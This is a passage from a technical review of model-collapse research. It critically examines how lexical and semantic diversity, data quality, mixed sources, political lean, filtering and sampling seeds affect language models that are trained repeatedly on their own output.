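In an earlier version of their analysis, which used 14 properties and 200 clusters from one Reddit dataset, the result for semantic diversity depended on what else was in the regression. When semantic diversity was the only predictor, more of it was associated with larger losses, although this was statistically significant only for losses of diversity at a ratio of 1/4. When the team added vocabulary size, more semantic diversity was instead associated with smaller losses.

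This can happen when two properties tend to rise together. Suppose each unit of lexical diversity adds 2 to the loss, each unit of semantic diversity subtracts 1, and clusters with one more unit of semantic diversity usually have 0.8 more units of lexical diversity. In a regression on semantic diversity alone, each unit will then appear to increase the loss by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A regression that includes both properties shows semantic diversity's own effect of −1.

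For a developer, the figure of 0.6 may be more relevant, because adding posts about chemistry or sailing also adds the vocabulary of those subjects, and the two are hard to separate. Kovač and colleagues recommend adding variety of meaning without unnecessary variety of wording, but the regression cannot show how far this is possible. The effect also depended on how they measured variety of meaning. In one of the Reddit analyses, greater distance between each text and its 50 nearest neighbours was associated with larger rather than smaller losses of diversity.

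### Checking the measures

Two of the measures fall as the property they are named for rises. Self-BLEU, the measure of lexical diversity, calculates how many word sequences each text shares with the others. A high score means that the texts are alike, so researchers must reverse it to measure diversity. The paper's definition does not mention a reversal. If the team used the raw score, the main finding would mean that *less* varied wording leads to larger losses.

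The Reddit analysis suggests that they did reverse self-BLEU. They group it with vocabulary size, word entropy and the share of distinct words as signs of lexical diversity, and all four were associated with larger losses of semantic diversity. The last three need no reversal because they rise as wording becomes more varied. The finding therefore does not depend on self-BLEU alone, at least for that dataset.

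A more serious problem is that a high Gaussianity score may mean *low* Gaussianity. The team fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to a cluster's positions on the map and uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) as the score. AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability density that the fitted distribution gives to the data. A lower AIC indicates a better fit, so the score would run opposite to Gaussianity unless the team reversed it.

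Reversing the sign would not make it a measure of shape, however. A Gaussian on a two-dimensional map has five parameters, and when researchers fit it to *n* points in the standard way, the formula reduces to

AIC = 10 + *n*(2 + 2 ln 2π + ln *D*)

Here *D* is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a number that grows as the points spread over a larger area. Nothing else about the points' arrangement affects the score, so a ring of points and a bell-shaped cloud with the same *n* and *D* get the same score. The measure therefore reflects how widely the texts spread across the map, which is close to semantic diversity. The four significant results for Gaussianity are not evidence about the shape of the data.

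Text length also affects most measures of lexical diversity, because longer texts contain more distinct words and have more chances to share phrases with other texts. Including length in the regression helps, but it fully removes this effect only if the relation between length and diversity is roughly linear.

### Correlation and the one direct test

According to the abstract, lexical diversity "is found to amplify these shifts", but the regressions show only a correlation. The clusters come from existing text and differ in many ways. Posts with unusually varied wording may also contain more jokes, lists, links or typing errors, any of which could be hard for a small model to reproduce. Regression can adjust only for the properties it includes. A direct test would be to rewrite the same posts with a wide vocabulary and again with a narrow one, keeping the topics fixed, and run the loop on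 both versions.

Quality is the only one of the six properties that Kovač and colleagues changed directly. They compared chains that started from higher- and lower-quality human texts in the Twitter and Reddit datasets. Chains with better human data ended with better output in every dataset, which is unsurprising because they also began with better output. The relative scores are more informative, but the paper is inconsistent about them. In the appendix text, the team reports no strong differences in either Reddit dataset. In the caption of the figure showing the same results, they report that higher quality slowed the decline in both and that losses began only at higher values of *r*. The conclusion of an earlier version matches the appendix text, stating that quality helped on Twitter but not on Reddit.

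Higher quality thus slowed the decline in some datasets, but it is unclear from the paper which ones. It did little to protect diversity, with a visible effect only in the senators' tweets, where low-quality data seemed to lead to larger losses of diversity.

### Should developers choose less varied wording?

Kovač and colleagues suggest that using only high-quality data, or keeping lexical diversity low when semantic diversity is also low, "may be efficient strategies" against harmful shifts. The advice about quality has better support because it rests on an experiment as well as correlations. The two recommendations can also conflict, since the quality prompt calls for advanced vocabulary and selecting texts by this score might therefore increase lexical diversity.

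Another problem with the advice about wording is that relative scores don't measure the diversity a developer loses by filtering. Suppose unfiltered text gives a diversity of 0.50 after the first fine-tuning and 0.40 at the end, a relative score of 0.80. Filtered text might start at 0.30 and end at 0.29, a relative score of 0.97. The filtered chain has shifted less, but its output is less diverse than that of the unfiltered chain. If the filter removes dialects, technical terms or unusual turns of phrase, the developer has deliberately caused the kind of loss that makes model collapse worrying.

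Varied wording can also be useful in training. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compares ways of selecting lexically diverse French text for ModernBERT, a model that developers use mainly to analyse text rather than write it. With more diverse text, a substantially smaller dataset matched the performance of a larger one. The study trained models from scratch in a single round, with no machine-written text fed back in, so it does not contradict the results of Kovač and colleagues. Varied wording may help a model learn more in one round even though a chain of models loses more of that variety over 20 rounds. A developer who filtered out varied wording to prevent that loss would also give up its benefit in a single round.

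## Mixed sources, political lean and comparison with other studies

In the cluster experiment, each chain used text from one source, so a model trained on Reddit posts wrote only Reddit posts. Developers usually train a model on many sources at once, so a poor collection of tweets might also damage the encyclopaedia articles the model writes. Kovač and colleagues tested this with mixed data.

### Training on three sources at once

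The team combined 200 clusters each from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter into 200 mixed clusters, with one from each source, and ran a chain on each mixed cluster. At every generation, they used three separate instructions to have the model write equal numbers of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets. This let them measure the losses in each domain (a source of text with its own style).

The regressions had 18 predictors (six properties of the human text in each of three domains) and six outcomes (relative quality and relative diversity in each domain). Of the resulting 108 coefficients, 21 were significant. Eighteen of these were among the 36 that link a property to an outcome in the same domain. The other three were among the 72 that link different domains, for example the variety of wording in the tweets to the quality of the Wikipedia paragraphs.

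Chance alone could explain these three results. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 72 tests of effects that do not exist will produce 3.6 significant results on average. Within domains, chance would produce about two, far fewer than the 18 found. Both averages would be lower if the team adjusted the threshold for the number of tests, and the three results would then be harder to attribute to chance.

The significant effects of quality and of the two kinds of diversity each went in the same direction as in the single-source chains. The caption of the figure showing these effects links varied meaning and high quality to larger losses, but this is probably an error, because it contradicts both the paper's text and its table of single-source results.

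Kovač and colleagues conclude that the shifts are "highly modular", with each domain changing largely independently. The results are good evidence that a domain's own text matters most, but they cannot exclude small effects between domains. By a rough calculation, if a one-standard-deviation difference in a property of one domain changed an outcome in another by a tenth of a standard deviation, an experiment with 200 chains and 18 predictors would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

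The design would also miss any effect that mixing has on all chains equally. Every chain contained Wikipedia text, so if training on it made every model's tweets duller by the same amount, comparing clusters would not show the effect. Comparing the mixed chains with single-source chains on the same clusters would help, provided both used the same number of texts from the domain being studied.

The separate instructions may have helped the models keep the domains apart. Tweets and encyclopaedia paragraphs also differ enough in form for a model to distinguish them easily. Two Reddit communities with similar subjects and style might influence each other more.

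### Political lean

The team also studied shifts in political lean, which can happen without any loss of quality or diversity. They took 94,878 tweets that US senators posted in 2021 and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct score each tweet's lean from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. They then split the tweets into a left-wing and a right-wing group and built five datasets, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the tweets from the left-wing group.

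Strong leans in either direction shrank over the generations, but a moderate left lean grew and a moderate right lean turned into a left one. The share of neutral tweets rose, the shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets fell, and the shares of milder partisan tweets stayed about the same. Non-political tweets became only slightly more common, so the models kept writing about politics.

The paper describes the changes in average lean as three regimes: reduction, amplification and reversal. All three could result from a pull towards one point slightly left of neutral. This is an interpretation. The telephone game's formula, written in terms of the attractor's position *a* and the slope *s*, can illustrate it:

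final = *a* + *s*(initial − *a*)

With invented values of *a* = 45 and *s* = 0.4, the formula produces every pattern that the team observed:

| Average lean of the human tweets | Average lean at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | A strong left lean shrinks |
| 47 | 45.8 | A moderate left lean grows |
| 54 | 48.6 | A moderate right lean becomes a left lean |
| 80 | 59 | A strong right lean shrinks |

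Two of the paper's observations fit this account. The average moved further when the human tweets were more extreme, as it would if the pull grew with distance. The team also reports that the shift is smallest at a lean left of neutral. But five datasets are too few to show whether the relation is linear.

Kovač and colleagues instead suggest two mechanisms: models tend to write neutral tweets, and the remaining tweets tend to move left. When they excluded neutral tweets, the point of smallest shift moved further left. The two accounts are compatible. For example, if 40 per cent of the final tweets score a neutral 50 and the others average 42, the overall average is 45.2, and excluding the neutral tweets lowers it to 42.

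The position of this point may depend slightly on the model. When the team used one base model throughout a chain instead of switching between the four, the results were similar, but Falcon3-1B leaned slightly further left than the others and Llama-3.2-1B leaned slightly less to the left.

A larger uncertainty is whether the political scores are accurate. The team compared its quality scores with human ratings but reports no such check for political lean. Suppose the scoring model gives truly neutral tweets a score of 45. A pull towards true neutrality would then look like a pull to the left, and scoring errors would explain why moderate left leans seemed to grow and moderate right ones seemed to reverse. The finding that strong leans shrink would remain, because it does not depend on exactly where neutral lies. Asking people with different political views to rate a sample of the tweets would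 help settle this.

### A bias that can grow

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) that repeated training can strengthen the association between gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. After each round, they measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions in other human-written biographies.

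When the model wrote its training texts by continuing the openings of human biographies, the measure of inequality rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the measure rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell to 13.5. By the end of those runs, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 42 to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve. The later fall in inequality may therefore reflect the model's loss of ability more than any gain in fairness. A separate test of social bias gave higher scores at the end of both sets of runs than at the start.

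Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since inequality rose while the MMLU score barely changed. Their other indicator, perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It improved in every round, but the team calculated it on each round's own training data. Machine-written text is often easier to predict, so this improvement does not show that the model remained healthy.

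Growing gender bias and shrinking political extremes could have the same cause. If models favour the patterns most common in their original training, they might write more neutral tweets and more often describe nurses as women. Neither team tested this explanation. Kovač and colleagues warn that a study of a single dataset may find that repeated training amplifies or reduces bias, depending on the human text it starts from.

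### How closely the chains resemble the web

Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are much simpler than the web. They used small models, trained them only by fine-tuning, and studied only English text, with political tweets from a single country. They also passed text along a chain with one model per generation, and no person chose which outputs to keep.

Their pilot with up to 20 models per generation partly answers the concern about single chains, but it tested only how the losses vary with the share of machine-written text. Lexical diversity might have a different effect when many models contribute, and the domains might influence each other more. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on text from several models can limit collapse and preserve lexical diversity, though it has less effect on semantic diversity. The number of source models may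 therefore change the size of the losses even if their general relation to the share of machine-written text stays the same.

### Larger models and continued pre-training

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2 family, whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens (words or parts of words), starting from an empty prompt or from 3 or 64 tokens of its original training text. The team then continued pre-training the model on this output. Each round built on the previous round's model, whereas Kovač and colleagues started each round from a fresh base model and could add new human text.

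After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks had fallen in every setting, by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.7 to 2.2 for the larger one. The decline is therefore not limited to models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, although these losses are small. The team did not vary the wording or quality of the human text, so the experiment does not show whether either affects the decline.

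To control for the effect of the training procedure, Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models on a billion tokens from the original training collections instead of machine-written text. The larger model then scored 65.1 or 65.3, depending on the collection, compared with 64.5 after one round on its own output. One result for the smaller model looks like an error. More training on text from its original corpus reportedly raised its average from 59.9 to 66.3, above the larger model's starting score of 65.3. The paper also gives two different starting perplexities for each model. The larger model's control result is more believable, but it supports only a modest difference between original and machine-written text.

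The team then asked why the machine-written text was worse for training. Semantic diversity had no consistent relation with the benchmark scores. GPT-4o chose texts from the original corpus over first-round output in 77 to 91 per cent of comparisons, and over third-round output in 83 to 98 per cent. This suggests that lower quality was the reason, but the evidence is only a correlation: quality and benchmark scores both fell over the rounds.

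Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is "inherent to the training procedure" when a model trains on its own unselected output. That is a strong claim to base on one family of models, and it applies only to training without new human text. Earlier experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping old data can prevent the error from rising.

### Selecting which texts to keep

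People who use language models post some of the output and discard the rest, which the chains of Kovač and colleagues leave out. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu used a filter to represent this kind of selection. They ran chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. At each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on one of three sets:

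- all the passages
- a random 70 per cent
- the 70 per cent that scored highest for quality

A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored the passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary could keep their meaning.

The main outcome was how systematically sentences express meaning. "Ann sent a letter to Tom" and "The firm sent a bill to the client" describe similar events with the same structure, and a text with many such matches scores highly. LLaMA-2's score began at 0.41. By the tenth generation, it was 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with random selection and 0.48 with selection for quality. The two filters kept the same number of passages, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them. Using Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, to score the passages gave almost the same result, 0.47.

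The three researchers explain this through iterated learning. Learners first make a language more regular because regular patterns are easier to learn. If they don't need to communicate, they then lose useful distinctions too. The theory therefore predicts that the score will rise before it falls. It did so in the unfiltered chains, reaching 0.47 at the third generation.

That early rise could also mean that the first few rounds removed noise from the human text. To rule this out, the researchers started other chains from artificial text with a completely regular grammar. In those chains, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. Unfiltered runs that began with natural text differed by up to 0.04 at the tenth generation, so a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence for the theory.

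The researchers also misinterpret one of their measures. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to *r*^(−α), where *r* is its rank from most to least common. They treat a fall in α from 1.07 to 0.82 as evidence that rare words disappear. But a lower α means that frequency declines more slowly with rank, so the 1,000th most common word would rise from 0.06 to 0.35 per cent of the top word's frequency.

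The paper also miscites Shumailov and colleagues. It credits them with a *Nature* correspondence that explains collapse through a conflict between simplicity and expressiveness, but the reference list gives only their original article on model collapse, which offers a statistical explanation. These errors weaken the paper's theoretical case more than its comparison of filters.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter, using the 7-billion-parameter model's own perplexity to choose among its texts. After one round, no version of this filter raised the average score above the original model's. The two studies' results may differ because a separate scorer adds outside information, whereas a model's own perplexity does not. This is a guess, since the studies differ in so many other ways. Researchers could test it by applying both filters to the same chains and comparing them on the same measures.

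### Measures of diversity and random seeds

Words can disappear from a model's output while the use of the remaining words becomes more even. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on its own output for nine generations. With a training temperature of 1, samples of 13,000 words from the last generation contained 24 per cent fewer distinct words than samples from the first model. But the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by nearly half, because common words took up less of the text.

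Whether each measure showed a loss or a gain of diversity depended on the temperature. All of them showed a loss at 0.7 and a gain at 1.25. The measure based on the single most common word changed from loss to gain at about 0.93, and the number of distinct words did so at about 1.04. Srivastava also found that fine-tuning on human text can reduce the number of distinct words while improving a model's predictions, so a drop in that number does not always indicate damage.

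The chains of Kovač and colleagues used different models, a different filter on improbable words and a temperature of 1.5, so these thresholds do not apply to them. They still need several measures, because their main measure of diversity loss concerns meaning, and a fall in it does not show whether the vocabulary also shrank. Srivastava cites their finding on lexical diversity but does not test it, and none of the other later studies discussed here repeats the cluster experiment.

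The random numbers used to generate text can also affect the results. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a program for running language models. If a user sets one random seed for a batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same sequence of random draws for every text in the batch. If the user keeps that seed for the next generation, the draws again favour the same words, which training has already made more likely.

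With StableLM-2-1.6B, using the same seed for every prompt and generation reduced the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. Changing the shared seed at each generation kept the share at about 0.95, and giving every prompt its own seed kept it above 0.99. Some rapid losses of diversity in experiments on repeated training may therefore come from the sampling software. Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in one other team's published pipeline but did not check most others.

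Kovač and colleagues repeated their chains with five seeds, but this would not remove the problem if all the texts in a chain shared one seed. Switching between four base models would probably reduce the problem, because the same random draws would lead to different words in models that tokenize text differently. The team could check its code to see whether each prompt had its own seed, which would rule the problem out.
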